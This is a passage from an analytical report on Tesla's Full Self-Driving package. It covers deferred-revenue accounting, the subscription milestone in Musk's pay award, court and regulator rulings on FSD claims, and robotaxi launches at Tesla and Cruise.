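| Deferred revenue at the start of the year | 3,536 | 3,599 |
| Added by new sales | 1,343 | 1,083 |
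| Net changes to existing contracts, including exchange rates | −92 | +141 |
| Counted as revenue | −1,188 | −956 |
| Deferred revenue at the end of the year | 3,599 | 3,867 |

The $3,867 million and $956 million totals both include internet access, Supercharging and updates as well as FSD, and the note gives no breakdown. Attributing either total entirely to self-driving would overstate the amount at stake, perhaps by a lot.

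Service revenue arrives steadily and feature revenue arrives in jumps, so a large release may show up in the quarterly figures. Tesla expected to count $904 million of its end-of-2025 balance as revenue over the following twelve months, or about $226 million a quarter. It counted $218 million in the first quarter of 2026 (Tesla, 2026), which looks like steady service revenue. In the first quarter of 2025 it counted $258 million, nearly a third of the $815 million it took from its opening balance that year. That could reflect a driving feature, or services that happened to run out early in the year.

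The same release matters much more to Tesla in a bad quarter. Tesla's *Form 10-Q* (2025) gives operating profits of $2,717 million for the third quarter of 2024 and $1,624 million for the third quarter of 2025. Its *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) gives only $398 million for the second quarter of 2026. If it brought no new costs, the hypothetical $300 million release would have raised operating profit in those three quarters by 11%, 18% and 75%. That assumption is fairly realistic for software, because the company has usually paid the engineers by the time the software ships.

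### The definition in Musk's pay award

Musk's pay award consists of about 424 million Tesla shares in twelve equal tranches. He earns the first when Tesla's market value reaches $2 trillion and the company has met any one of twelve operational milestones. The second requires $2.5 trillion and two milestones, and the requirements rise with each tranche, reaching $8.5 trillion and all twelve milestones for the last. Eight of the milestones are profit targets. The other four are 20 million vehicles delivered, 10 million active FSD subscriptions, a million robots delivered and a million robotaxis in commercial operation.

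The first tranche would bring Musk between $8 billion and $10 billion. At a market value of $2 trillion, each of Tesla's 3.3 to 3.5 billion shares would be worth roughly $570 to $610, and Musk has to give up $334.09 on each share he receives.

The proxy statement Tesla sent to shareholders before the vote defines FSD, for the purposes of the award, as "an advanced driving system, regardless of the marketing name used" that can perform "transportation tasks that provide autonomous or similar functionality under specified driving conditions". Electrek quoted the definition and called it extremely vague.

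Nearly every phrase in the definition is open to interpretation. Tesla can rename the product and still count all its subscriptions. The driving conditions could be the whole road network or a few motorways in dry weather, and the definition does not specify who chooses them. The most important words are "or similar". A car that steers through a city while its driver watches the road does much of what an autonomous car does, so a director could reasonably call it similar. A stricter director could reply that a system needing a person's constant attention is not similar to an autonomous one.

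Tesla's own practice points towards the looser reading. In its quarterly updates, it reports the number of "Active FSD Subscriptions", which it says it counts in accordance with Musk's award. Those customers have FSD (Supervised), which Tesla says in the same updates requires active supervision and does not make the car autonomous. The updates do not bind the directors who will eventually decide, but it would be awkward for them to reject ten million subscriptions that Tesla had publicly counted for years.

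### Counting to ten million

Tesla first published the count with its results for the last quarter of 2025. It later added figures for earlier quarters.

| End of quarter | Active FSD subscriptions |
|---|---|
| Q2 2025 | 0.95 million |
| Q3 2025 | 1.04 million |
| Q4 2025 | 1.10 million |
| Q1 2026 | 1.28 million |
| Q2 2026 | 1.48 million |
| Q3 2026 | 1.74 million |

Stumpf reported the latest figure on 21 October 2026 in *Tesla Says 75% Of New Car Buyers Subscribe To FSD*. It is 67% higher than a year earlier and a little over a sixth of the way to the milestone.

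Tesla's count of "subscribers" excludes free trials but includes everyone who bought the package outright. Outright buyers made up 70% of the first published count, according to Electrek's *Tesla discloses ‘FSD subscriber’ count for the first time*. By the third quarter of 2026, their share had fallen to about half. In nine months, monthly subscribers rose from about 330,000 to about 870,000, while outright buyers rose from about 770,000 to about 870,000. Most of the growth therefore came from people who can cancel, although Stumpf notes that Tesla does not yet publish how many do.

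Tesla mentions no exclusions except free trials, so the count appears to include the estimated 300,000 people who bought FSD for cars with the HW3 computer, who would make up about 17% of the total. Someone who paid in 2019 for a car that would drive itself may still count towards the milestone for Musk's pay, even though they now know that the car will never do so.

Tesla added 260,000 subscriptions in the third quarter of 2026. If it kept adding that many every quarter, it would reach 10 million around September 2034, a year before Musk forfeits any unearned shares. On the looser reading, he could meet this milestone without Tesla ever selling a car that drives unsupervised. The target would still be hard to reach, because Tesla had delivered only 9.7 million cars in total by the middle of 2026. It would need far more cars on the road or a much larger share of owners paying for FSD.

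As of 31 March 2026, Tesla judged only the milestone of 20 million vehicles to be probable within the ten years of Musk's pay award. It did not judge the milestones of 10 million subscriptions and a million robotaxis to be probable. Once Tesla considers a milestone probable, it has to start charging the value of a tranche of the award against its profits, and the tranches it had not yet begun to charge were worth roughly $10 billion each. Musk can therefore predict a million robotaxis on an earnings call without affecting Tesla's reported profit, but treating that milestone as probable in the accounts would reduce reported profit for years.

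### Who certifies the milestone

Tesla's disinterested directors, those with no personal stake in the award, have to certify that Musk has met each milestone. They have much more freedom over what counts as FSD than over market value, which Tesla averages over both six months and thirty days. The filing also mentions a "deemed achievement of certain product goals", so Musk may be able to meet the target without an actual count of ten million.

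A special committee of two directors, board chair Robyn Denholm and Kathleen Wilson-Thompson, designed the award. Denholm defended it in a September 2025 interview, which Tesla filed as its *Schedule 14A* (2025), by saying that Musk would receive nothing unless he met ambitious goals. Some opposing shareholders objected that most of the board had close ties to Musk. The adviser Glass Lewis' *Proxy Paper* (2025) recommended voting against the award because it would dilute other shareholders too much.

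The State Board of Administration of Florida, which manages the state's public pension money, took the opposite view. In *Steering Governance*, it told other shareholders that the operational milestones were "tangible, measurable outcomes". It also praised the long delays before the shares vest. Shares that Musk earns in the first five years vest only after seven and a half years, and those he earns later vest after ten. Teslarati reported that about 75% of the votes were in favour of the award.

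The State Board of Administration of Florida was right that anyone with access to Tesla's billing records can count subscriptions, but the definition of the product is much less measurable. The public argument before the vote was mostly about the size of the award. The long vesting periods give Musk a reason to care about Tesla's value in the 2030s, but they do less to guard against an early certification because, as the board itself pointed out, later falls do not undo a milestone once he has earned the tranche.

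### Whether the money changed a release or a definition

Tesla clearly has a motive to say that it has delivered functions and to define Full Self-Driving loosely, but it is harder to identify a decision it would have made differently without that motive.

Tesla added "supervised" to the name Full Self-Driving in March 2024, about eighteen months before the board granted Musk's award, so the award is unlikely to explain the change. Accounting may have played some part, because a company that promises new customers less has less to deliver later and can count more of the price as revenue on the day of sale. New deferrals fell from 1.85% of automotive sales revenue in 2024 to 1.65% in 2025, which is loosely consistent with that explanation, but they would also have fallen if fewer customers had bought the package outright or Tesla had charged less for it. Pressure from regulators and lawsuits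 is a simpler explanation for the new name.

Tesla recognized less deferred revenue in 2025 than in 2024, and the deferred balance grew, even though operating profit for the first nine months fell from $5,493 million to $2,946 million. If Tesla were timing its releases to rescue weak results, it should have recognized more deferred revenue when profits fell.

The second quarter of 2026 is a better test of whether Tesla releases deferred revenue whenever it needs to raise profit. Profit was very low, and Tesla had new functions that might have justified a release. It began sending a reduced version of its latest driving software to HW3 cars, and more European countries approved FSD. Yet when Tesla listed what had moved its revenue and profit that quarter, it mentioned growth in FSD subscriptions but no release of deferred revenue. This is some evidence that it doesn't release the revenue whenever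 it needs to, though it might have had little left that it could justify recognizing.

Soon after shareholders approved Musk's pay award, Tesla decided to stop selling FSD for a single payment. *Soon you'll only be able to rent Tesla's FSD* (Daniel, 2026) mentioned the award's goal of 10 million subscriptions alongside Musk's announcement. The goal may plausibly have influenced the decision, since $99 a month attracts people who would never pay $8,000 at once. But outright purchases also count towards the goal, and those buyers cannot cancel. If Tesla had wanted only to raise the count, it could have kept selling the package both ways. Teslarati suggested more ordinary reasons, such as a lower entry price and a simpler offer.

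Musk's pay award has changed how Tesla counts FSD "subscriptions". The figure Tesla reports now includes people who never subscribed, and the company gives the terms of the award as the reason. Electrek also attributes Tesla's decision to publish the figure at all to the award. The change affected what Tesla tells investors, but not the software or what any customer had bought. It also means that the most widely quoted measure of FSD's success is the one Musk's pay depends on.

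### What the accounting rules and the auditor can catch

Under ASC 606, Tesla cannot count the price of an unfinished function as revenue just because the customer has paid for it. Each year, Tesla has to publish its balance of this deferred revenue, the amount it recognized as revenue, and the amount it expects to recognize over the next twelve months. If Tesla decided that it had delivered everything, investors would see the balance drop.

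PricewaterhouseCoopers audits Tesla's annual accounts, according to Tesla's *Amendment No. 1 to Annual Report on Form 10-K/A*. On the cover of its annual report for 2025, Tesla (2025) indicated that the auditor had also reported on its internal financial controls, and left the box for corrections to earlier accounts unchecked. The quarterly accounts, where a release of deferred revenue would first appear, are unaudited, so an optimistic judgment made in the spring may not be fully audited until the following winter.

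An auditor can confirm that an update reached customers' cars on a certain date, and can ask why Tesla allocated $2,000 of the price to the missing function instead of $4,000. Whether supervised driving is what someone bought in 2016 depends on advertisements, order pages and contract law. The auditor has to judge what Tesla still owes, because the size of the liability depends on it, but that judgment does not bind a customer who wants a refund. The disinterested directors certify the ten million subscriptions, and the auditor has no say in that decision.

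## What courts and regulators decided about Full Self-Driving

A customer who disagrees with Tesla about what it still owes can sue, go to arbitration or complain to a regulator. In December 2025, California's motor vehicle regulator found that Tesla had advertised Full Self-Driving (FSD) misleadingly. In October 2026, a court in Seoul found that Tesla had not broken its contract with a group of Korean owners, and a federal appeals court stopped Californian buyers from suing as a group. These outcomes are compatible because a company can mislead the public and still fulfill its contracts, and a court can block a group lawsuit without examining either question.

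### The Seoul court and the meaning of the contract

Tesla began selling FSD in South Korea around March 2017, for 7 million won and later 9 million. In December 2024, 98 owners sued its Korean subsidiary for refunds. At a hearing in March 2026, their lawyer, Hwang Yoon-koo, said the option would not work before the cars reached the scrapyard, according to Asia Business Daily's *"Government Regulation Is the Issue"...Tesla Denies Responsibility*. The owners argued that nine years without the function amounted to impossibility of performance. Tesla replied that it had never agreed to provide Level 5 driving by a particular date, that government rules had caused the delay, and that it had largely met its obligation by introducing supervised FSD in Korea in November 2025.

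The Seoul Central District Court ruled for Tesla on 29 October 2026. By then, 88 plaintiffs were each seeking up to 9 million won (about $6,700), according to Claims Journal's *South Korean Court Rejects Tesla Owners' Lawsuit Seeking 'Full Self-Driving' Refunds* (2026). The court rejected their reading of FSD as Level 5 and held that the package did not promise driving without human intervention. It found that Tesla had supplied the basic Autopilot and Enhanced Autopilot functions, as well as a recent update that gave older cars with the HW3 computer city driving and recognition of traffic lights and signs. The court said the remaining functions depended on technical progress and regulatory approval, and that buyers had known some could take a long time. It held that Tesla was not responsible for delays caused by complying with regulations in Korea or abroad.

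Hwang disputed the facts, saying the plaintiffs' cars could not run the package properly without new cameras and other hardware, according to IT之家's *买了FSD却不能用，韩国89名车主起诉特斯拉遭法院驳回* (2026). He also objected that the court had made customers bear the consequences of Tesla's failure to obtain approval, which he considered contrary to ordinary contract principles.

The outcome depended mostly on how the court read Tesla's promise. If Tesla had promised a car that drives without human help, supervised city driving would not count as delivery, and Musk's admission in April 2026 that HW3 cannot drive unsupervised would come close to admitting a breach. But the presiding judge, Kim Seok-beom, described Tesla's duty as delivering whatever self-driving functions were technically feasible and legally permitted. A seller can hardly break such a promise by failing to solve a technical problem, because the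 failure reduces what it owes.

There is a good argument for the court's approach to timing, because the contract set no deadline, the buyers knew that, and a judge who set one would be guessing how long an unsolved research problem should take. Regulation was also a real obstacle in Korea. Under Korea's trade agreement with the United States, cars built in America to American safety standards can use FSD without separate Korean approval, but cars built in China need the government's permission. A Tesla executive told the Korean parliament in October 2026 that about 45,000 of the 230,000 Teslas on Korean roads could run FSD.

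The argument is weaker for hardware, because Tesla chose the computer and cameras, and no regulator could have fixed an inadequate chip. The court held that the package never included unsupervised driving, so it did not have to decide who bears the loss when the seller's own equipment proves too weak.

### California's regulator and the meaning of the name

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) licenses companies to make and sell cars in the state and can suspend those licences over misleading advertising. In November 2023 it accused Tesla of advertising cars as equipped, or potentially equipped, with features that amounted to autonomous driving. The accusation covered marketing from May 2021 onward that used the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", as well as a sentence about trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". Tesla had removed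 that sentence from its order page in 2019 but was still using it elsewhere in its marketing two years later.

An administrative law judge held a five-day hearing in July 2025. In a proposed decision that November, the judge ruled against Tesla and, according to Electrek, called the name Full Self-Driving "actually, unambiguously false". The DMV adopted the findings on 16 December 2025.

The test was whether Tesla's words gave a misleading impression of what its cars could do. California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) explains that the cars could not operate as autonomous vehicles when Tesla advertised them and still could not at the time of the decision. That was enough for a violation, so the DMV did not have to decide what any buyer's contract required, whether a particular customer had read the advertisement, or how much anyone had lost. It also gave little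 weight to Tesla's forward-looking wording that the system was "designed to be able to" make certain trips, and compared that claim with what the cars could do at the time.

The judge had proposed suspending Tesla's California manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. The DMV reduced the penalty by permanently staying the manufacturing suspension and giving Tesla 60 days to deal with the term "Autopilot" or face a 30-day suspension of its dealer licence. Tesla had already changed "Full Self-Driving Capability" to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", which satisfied the DMV on that name.

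On 17 February 2026 the DMV announced that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and would keep both licences (California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026)). Tesla had gone further in January and discontinued Autopilot as a separate product in the United States and Canada. Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026) notes that this also steered owners towards paying for FSD.

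The DMV had strong leverage over Tesla because a month without sales in California would have hurt any car company, especially one that sells only through its own website and stores. It used that leverage to change what Tesla told future customers. Owners who had bought FSD under the old name got no refund, no upgrade and no ruling on what they were owed. The remedy is also awkward for them, because supervised driving is the narrower product that Tesla offered in Seoul as fulfillment of the old promise.

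Two weeks before the DMV's decision, Tesla won a case about similar statements. Pension funds that owned Tesla shares had accused Musk and the company of misleading investors about the safety of its driving technology. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, upheld the dismissal of their claims. It reasoned that because Tesla had stated the need for a "fully attentive driver", Musk had in effect said only that a driver was safer with the technology than without it (Bloomberg Government's *Tesla, Elon Musk End Investor Autopilot Accusations on Appeal* (2025)). The two decisions do not conflict, because the name FSD could exaggerate what a car can do even if a driver is safer with the system on.

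### LoSavio v. Tesla: who saw the hardware claim?

Thomas LoSavio bought a Model S in early 2017 and paid $8,000 for Enhanced Autopilot and FSD together. He and several other owners sued Tesla in September 2022. In May 2024, the federal district court dismissed their warranty claims, the part of the case closest to the Seoul lawsuit. The court allowed claims for fraud, negligence and violation of California's consumer protection laws to proceed, but only if they rested on the statement that Tesla's cars already had the hardware for full self-driving or on Musk's prediction that a Tesla would soon drive itself across the country.

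LoSavio wanted to sue on behalf of other buyers in a class action. A judge must first certify the class and, if the claim is for money, must find that the questions its members share outweigh those that differ between members. Under California's consumer laws many questions are shared, because the test is whether a statement would mislead a reasonable consumer. The court can also assume that an important false statement influenced every member, but only if every member was exposed to it.

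Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California certified the classes on 18 August 2025. In her *Redacted Order Certifying Classes and Appointing Counsel* (2025), she relied on Tesla's unusual way of selling cars. The hardware claim had been on the website's Autopilot page from October 2016 until August 2024, and that page was typically Tesla's only written description of how the features worked. Lin thought it reasonable to infer that almost everyone who spent thousands of dollars on the package had read the page.

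Tesla produced traffic figures to show that few buyers had seen its Autopilot page. In December 2019, more than 11 million people visited its website, but only about 14,000 visited that page. Judge Lin replied that most visitors were not buying FSD, so the figures did not measure what share of buyers had seen the page. But she refused to certify a class based on Musk's cross-country prediction. He had made it four times, mostly on Twitter, where one version drew only about 300 engagements.

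Lin also rejected the argument that Tesla's disclaimers cancelled the hardware claim, because a customer could believe both that the car had the right equipment and that Tesla would switch on the software only after regulators approved it. She noted evidence that Tesla had never applied to deploy a car at Level 3 or above in California, a necessary step towards approval. Buyers might therefore have blamed regulators for a delay that was really technical. The Seoul court excused regulatory delay under a different country's rules, but Lin's point suggests that any court could ask whether the seller had submitted anything for approval before excusing such a delay.

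On 16 October 2026 three Ninth Circuit judges reversed the class certification. They held that LoSavio could not show that every member of the class had seen the statement, because buyers could order FSD without visiting the Autopilot page. According to Ehsan's *Tesla Just Won in Court* (2026), the decision is unpublished and does not bind courts in other cases. The judges did not decide whether the hardware claim was true, and the lawsuit continues before Lin. LoSavio's lawyers said the panel had not fully appreciated "the importance of the hardware statement to Tesla's marketing campaign" (Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026)). The drivers have since asked the full Ninth Circuit to clarify the standard and let the class claims go ahead, according to Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class*.

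Lin's inference seems more realistic about how people buy an $8,000 option. But the appeals judges had a point, since some buyers surely learned about FSD from a friend, a video or the news. David Waller, the Kentucky owner who later sued Tesla, relied partly on news articles. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby that supported Tesla in the appeal, warned that certifying such classes would raise costs for businesses and consumers.

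Under the Ninth Circuit's approach, a seller benefits from keeping its boldest statements off the page where customers pay. Ehsan expects future class actions to do better when they are based on material that every buyer saw. The obvious example is the name "Full Self-Driving Capability", which customers could hardly miss when placing an order. The DMV had judged that name misleading, but LoSavio's surviving legal claims were not based on it.

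### What losing class status does to the expected penalty

When she certified the classes, Lin observed that members had little reason to sue alone because individual losses were fairly low and litigation was expensive. A class action lets one case cover all of them. Without it, a seller that has broken its promise pays only the buyers who bring their own claims.

The relabelling model from the first section, with the same invented figures, gives an idea of the difference. Delivery costs $6,000 per buyer, and relabelling costs $1,500 plus a penalty of $10,000 for each buyer who wins in court. Suppose a claim has an even chance of success, and let s be the share of buyers whose claims reach a court. The expected cost of relabelling is then

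$1,500 + s × 0.5 × $10,000.

| Who claims | Expected penalty per buyer | Total cost of relabelling | Cheaper course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every buyer, through a class action | $5,000 | $6,500 | Deliver |
| One buyer in ten, separately | $500 | $2,000 | Relabel |
| One buyer in a hundred, separately | $50 | $1,550 | Relabel |

The buyers' case is equally strong in every row. If only one buyer in ten sues, relabelling is still far cheaper than delivery, even when every claim is certain to succeed. The table somewhat exaggerates the contrast, because class actions often settle for less than the full loss and a company has to pay lawyers for each separate case it fights. It also leaves out regulators, who can impose a penalty even if no buyer sues.

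Tesla had already reduced its exposure by adding an arbitration clause to its purchase agreements. Since May 2017, the clause has sent most disputes to a private hearing that replaces a court case, unless the buyer opts out. Waller's agreement gave him 30 days to opt out by letter. Lin's damages classes therefore included only Californians who had paid before the clause existed or had opted out of it.

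The court blacked out the number of people in the classes, but Particle's *Tesla Faces Class-Action Backlash Over Long-Promised Self-Driving* puts it at roughly 3,000. If that estimate is right, the arbitration clause has protected Tesla from far more claims than the Ninth Circuit did. If 3,000 people had each recovered $8,000, Tesla would have paid about $24 million, or 1.5% of its operating profit for the third quarter of 2025. The larger risk was that a jury would find the hardware claim false and encourage owners elsewhere to bring claims.

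### Owners who claimed alone

A few owners have recovered their money through individual claims rather than a class action. Ben Gawiser bought a Model 3 in August 2021 and paid $10,000 for FSD. He asked Tesla for a refund in November 2025 and again in January 2026, when the company told him his only remedy was to have a service centre check the system. He then filed in small claims court in Travis County, Texas, as Tesla's arbitration clause allows. Electrek's *This Tesla owner won $10k in court for Tesla's FSD lies* reports that filing and serving the claim cost him $72.88.

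Tesla did not respond, and the court gave Gawiser a default judgment of $10,672.88. Tesla missed the deadline to contest it, then asked for more time five days later, saying it had received no notice of the hearing. In spring 2026 Gawiser was still trying to collect, and had paid another $240 for an order that would let officers seize Tesla's property. Because he won by default, the judgment does not show how a court would read the contract if Tesla defended itself.

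Marc Dobin, a lawyer in Washington, spent a year in arbitration and recovered the $10,000 he had paid for FSD on his wife's car. Tangermann, in *ADAS Family*, described Tesla as "shockingly unprepared for the hearing".

Gawiser's costs show that suing individually can be worthwhile, at least in a state whose small claims court can hear a $10,000 case. But Electrek knows of only a few owners who have won, out of hundreds of thousands who bought the package. Tesla may just be disorganised about such claims. It would also make financial sense for a company to defend small cases carelessly while few customers brought them, and to spend its money on defeating class actions.

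### The claims still waiting

Waller's lawsuit, filed on 4 June 2026, is the first major American class action to build on Musk's admission about the HW3 computer. It covers cars with HW3 or earlier computers. His law firm, Migliaccio & Rathod LLP, proposed a nationwide class, which according to Electrek consists of buyers who opted out of arbitration in 27 states, not including California. Waller accuses Tesla of fraud, unjust enrichment, violating Kentucky's consumer protection law and breaching an express warranty, which is a specific promise about the product.

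The warranty claim could bring an American court closer to the issue in Seoul, which is what Tesla promised the people who paid. Waller also has better evidence that Tesla's claims were false than LoSavio had when he sued, because Tesla's chief executive has said that the older hardware is inadequate. Waller may still face the objection that defeated LoSavio's class, because his fraud claims depend partly on what buyers read before paying.

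Time limits on lawsuits are another obstacle for early buyers, some of whom paid almost ten years before the case began. Waller argues that the limit began to run only with Musk's admission on 22 April 2026, because owners could not have known earlier that the hardware was inadequate. If a court disagrees, a seller could defeat many claims by saying the feature was coming until the time limit had passed.

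In Australia, the class action Hansen v Tesla Motors Australia began in the Federal Court in February 2025. It covers people who bought or leased a Model 3 or Model Y between May 2021 and February 2025, and combines the claim about self-driving hardware with complaints about sudden braking and battery range. Levine found no settlement when he revised *Tesla Australia Self-Driving Class Action Update* (2025) in August 2026. The parties were still exchanging evidence, and the court had scheduled another procedural hearing for 1 September. Tesla denies misdescribing its products.

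The owners' group in the Netherlands is still preparing its claim, so no court has ruled on it. Tesla responded to the campaign by telling owners to "be patient", according to Electrek.

Ten owners in China have sued together for refunds and for damages of three times the price of FSD or of the whole car, much more per buyer than the Korean owners sought. At a first hearing in Beijing, Tesla responded that some features already worked and the rest were under development. A similar argument succeeded in Seoul, but Chinese courts aren't bound by Korean rulings.

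### Which decisions dealt with the promise itself

| Decision | Type of ruling | Result | Left undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Central District Court, October 2026 | Interpretation of the contract | Tesla did not breach it | Whether the advertising misled the public |
| California DMV, December 2025 | Judgment of advertising | "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading | What Tesla owes earlier buyers |
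| Ninth Circuit, investors' case, December 2025 | Judgment of statements to investors | The claims failed | What Tesla promised its customers |
| LoSavio v. Tesla, August 2025 and October 2026 | Procedural | Lin certified the classes and the Ninth Circuit reversed her | Whether the hardware claim was true |
| Gawiser's small claims case, April 2026 | Procedural, by default | $10,672.88 for the owner | Whether Tesla had a defence |

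Of these decisions, only the Seoul judgment interpreted the purchase contract. The DMV judged Tesla's advertising to the public, and the Ninth Circuit, in the pension funds' case, judged Tesla's statements to investors. Both LoSavio rulings and Gawiser's default judgment were procedural. Dobin's arbitration ended in a refund for one buyer and set no rule for others.

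## Robotaxi launches at Tesla, Cruise and Waymo

Robotaxi passengers get the ride they pay for the same day, while buyers of Full Self-Driving (FSD) had to wait years to learn what they had bought. Robotaxi companies make their promises about the future mainly to investors. They announce launch dates, numbers of cities and revenue targets, and when a date arrives they have to decide what to call the service they have ready. That pressure might lead a company to send out cars too early, or to call a service driverless while its staff still monitor it.

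### Who was watching the car

A robotaxi with an empty driver's seat may still have human help. An employee may be sitting in the passenger seat or following in another car, and robotaxi companies also employ remote staff to help cars that are stuck or in situations their software can't handle.

| Service | Who was in the car or watching it | Where it ran | What the company called it |
|---|---|---|---|
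| Cruise, October 2023 | Nobody in the car; a remote assistance team | San Francisco | Driverless |
| Tesla, June 2025 | A monitor in the front passenger seat | Part of Austin | Robotaxi |
| Tesla, later in 2025 | A driver behind the wheel | San Francisco Bay Area | Ride-hailing "using Robotaxi technology" |
| Tesla, January 2026 | Nobody in a few of the cars; staff in a car behind | Part of Austin | "No safety monitor in the car" |
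| Tesla, April 2026 | Nobody in the car, according to Tesla | Parts of Dallas and Houston | Unsupervised |
| Waymo, November 2026 | Nobody in the car; remote staff | 13 areas | Fully autonomous |

Of the three companies, Tesla uses its brand name, Robotaxi, for the widest range of services. Its Bay Area cars have human drivers, and in October 2025, according to Electrek, Tesla described the service there fairly carefully, as one that used Robotaxi technology. In July 2026 it told investors that Robotaxi was "now live in seven major metros". The seven included the Bay Area, and Tesla disclosed only in a footnote that the cars there ran on FSD (Supervised).

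Tesla's finance chief, Vaibhav Taneja, said the Bay Area cars had drivers "due to regulations". But by January 2026 Tesla had not applied for the permit it would need to test without drivers in California, according to TTNews' *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Drivers Start in Austin* (2026). Judge Lin had noted that Tesla had not filed a similar application for customers' cars.

### Tesla's forecasts and what arrived

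| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| January 2025: rides in Austin in June with "no one in the car" | A launch in June with a monitor in every car |
| July 2025: service for about half the US population by the end of the year | Part of Austin, with monitors, and the Bay Area, with drivers |
| October 2025: no safety drivers in large parts of Austin by the end of the year | First public rides without a monitor on 22 January 2026, in a few cars |
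| January 2026: seven more metropolitan areas by the end of June | Two by the deadline and three more in July |
| April 2026: a dozen states by the end of the year | Two states without drivers by mid-November, and California with them |

In January 2025 Musk made an unusually clear forecast, telling investors that Tesla would begin "unsupervised, no one in the car" rides in Austin that June (Mathews, 2025). Tesla launched on time, but with about a dozen cars, each with a human observer in front, according to Techdirt's *Trump NHTSA ‘Investigates’ Tesla Robotaxis* (2025). A month later Musk said that Tesla would "probably" reach half the US population by the end of the year, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Robotaxis Are Nowhere Near Musk’s Outlandish Vision* (2026). By October he was hoping for eight to ten metropolitan areas, subject to approval, according to a summary of that quarter's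 call by the software company VectorShift.

When Musk announced the first rides without a monitor in January 2026, Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, said that they involved only "a few" cars. Levin (2026), in *Elon Musk Promised Self-Driving Cars For Years*, noticed what looked like a chase car in a passenger's video, and The Drive (2026) reported that Tesla staff were following the taxis in separate vehicles. There was no employee in the car, as Musk had promised a year earlier, but calling the rides "unsupervised" was an exaggeration because staff were supervising from the car behind. That may well have been a sensible way to begin, and it suggests that Tesla cared about more than the announcement.

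Tesla's shares rose by as much as 4% that day. The company was worth more than $1 trillion, so the gain at the peak was at least $40 billion, although other news may have contributed. Investors can bid up a company's shares when it launches a service, long before the service carries many passengers.

In April Tesla launched its robotaxi service in Dallas and Houston, where its investor presentation, *Q1 2026 Update* (2026), listed the service as "Ramping Unsupervised". The presentation also changed the label for the other five cities from "1H 2026" (the first half of the year), which Tesla had used in January, to "Preparations Underway", which sets no deadline. Electrek's *Tesla seems to say Robotaxi launch will be pushed back* (2026) pointed out the change. Electrek, which is often critical of Tesla, also suspected that some rides described as unsupervised still had people watching from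 outside the car.

Miami, Orlando and Tampa followed in July, the last two on the day before Tesla's results. Tesla then called seven areas "live", the same number it had promised in January, but it counted Austin and the Bay Area, where it already operated, in place of Phoenix and Las Vegas, where it had not opened.

A Reuters report carried by The Standard (2026) described service in several cities as limited to quieter districts outside the centre. Reuters reporters who tried it in Dallas and Houston found long waits and sometimes no cars. By then, passengers had paid for 2.5 million miles, of which 380,000, or about 15%, were in cars without a monitor. This means only that no monitor was inside the car, so those miles could include rides with a chase car behind or remote staff helping.

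These launches suggest that a company can meet a deadline with very few cars. Serving a whole city takes hundreds, but a handful in one suburb is enough for the company to list the city and report it to investors. Passengers still get the rides they pay for. Tesla's executives gave a different reason for starting small. Taneja said they wanted to solve problems with a small fleet under controlled conditions before adding many more cars, which a cautious company would also do.

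The service then grew quickly. *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reported in August that the whole Austin fleet appeared to be running without monitors, 14 months after the launch. Tesla announced on 3 September that it had passed a million unsupervised miles (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*), and by the end of that month the total was close to 3.2 million kilometres, or 2 million miles (苏, 2026, *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华*). Fort Worth became the seventh city without monitors on 2 November (IT之家, 2026, *特斯拉Robotaxi沃斯堡上线，无安全员服务开启*), and San Antonio had joined the list by 19 November (Kothari, *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas*).

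On 2 December Tesla announced 10 million "autonomous" miles. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, could not tell whether the figure included supervised rides or testing before the paid service began. If Tesla was counting only unsupervised miles, its total had grown fivefold in nine weeks, or about 20% a week. This is possible, since Tesla had reported double-digit weekly growth in the autumn. But "autonomous" is a looser word than "unsupervised", so the December and September totals may not be comparable.

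A tracker that relies partly on crowd-sourced data put Tesla's robotaxi fleet at more than 1,300 cars in December. Even if all of them qualified, Tesla would have 0.13% of the million robotaxis in Musk's pay award.

### Crashes and federal inquiries at Tesla

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration began asking about Tesla's robotaxis within days of their June 2025 launch, after videos appeared to show them breaking traffic laws. Tesla later told regulators that its Austin cars had been in nine crashes in six months of 2025, according to a Bloomberg story carried by TTNews. Claims Journal's version of the story gives the number as eight.

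By October 2025 the Austin cars had driven about 250,000 miles with nobody in the driver's seat. At that pace they would have covered about 375,000 miles in six months, which gives a rough estimate of one crash every 42,000 to 47,000 miles. Comparing this rate with that of ordinary drivers would be misleading, because many people never report minor bumps. The crash count also doesn't show how serious the crashes were or who caused them. Every car had a monitor who may have prevented other crashes, so the 2025 figures are a poor guide to the safety of the cars that ran without monitors in 2026.

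On 3 September 2026 Tesla began carrying passengers in the Cybercab, a two-seat car without a steering wheel or pedals. NHTSA opened an inquiry the same day. American carmakers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards. In *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), NHTSA asked how Tesla had done this, including how far it had relied on deciding that some standards do not apply to the Cybercab. According to 苏, the agency made 21 requests and, after granting Tesla a 30-day extension, set 30 October as the deadline.

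The inquiry deals with a familiar problem, since Tesla both built the car and judged which rules it had to meet. It does not concern crashes, and opening it was not a finding against Tesla. Some standards may make little sense for a car without a driver, and a regulator could agree with all of Tesla's judgments.

### Cruise and the crash of October 2023

General Motors, which owned about 80% of Cruise, told investors in 2021 that Cruise could bring in $50 billion a year by the end of the decade. The target for 2025 was $1 billion. In August 2023 California's utilities regulator let Cruise charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. About a week later, after one of its cars collided with a fire engine, the California DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet in the city.

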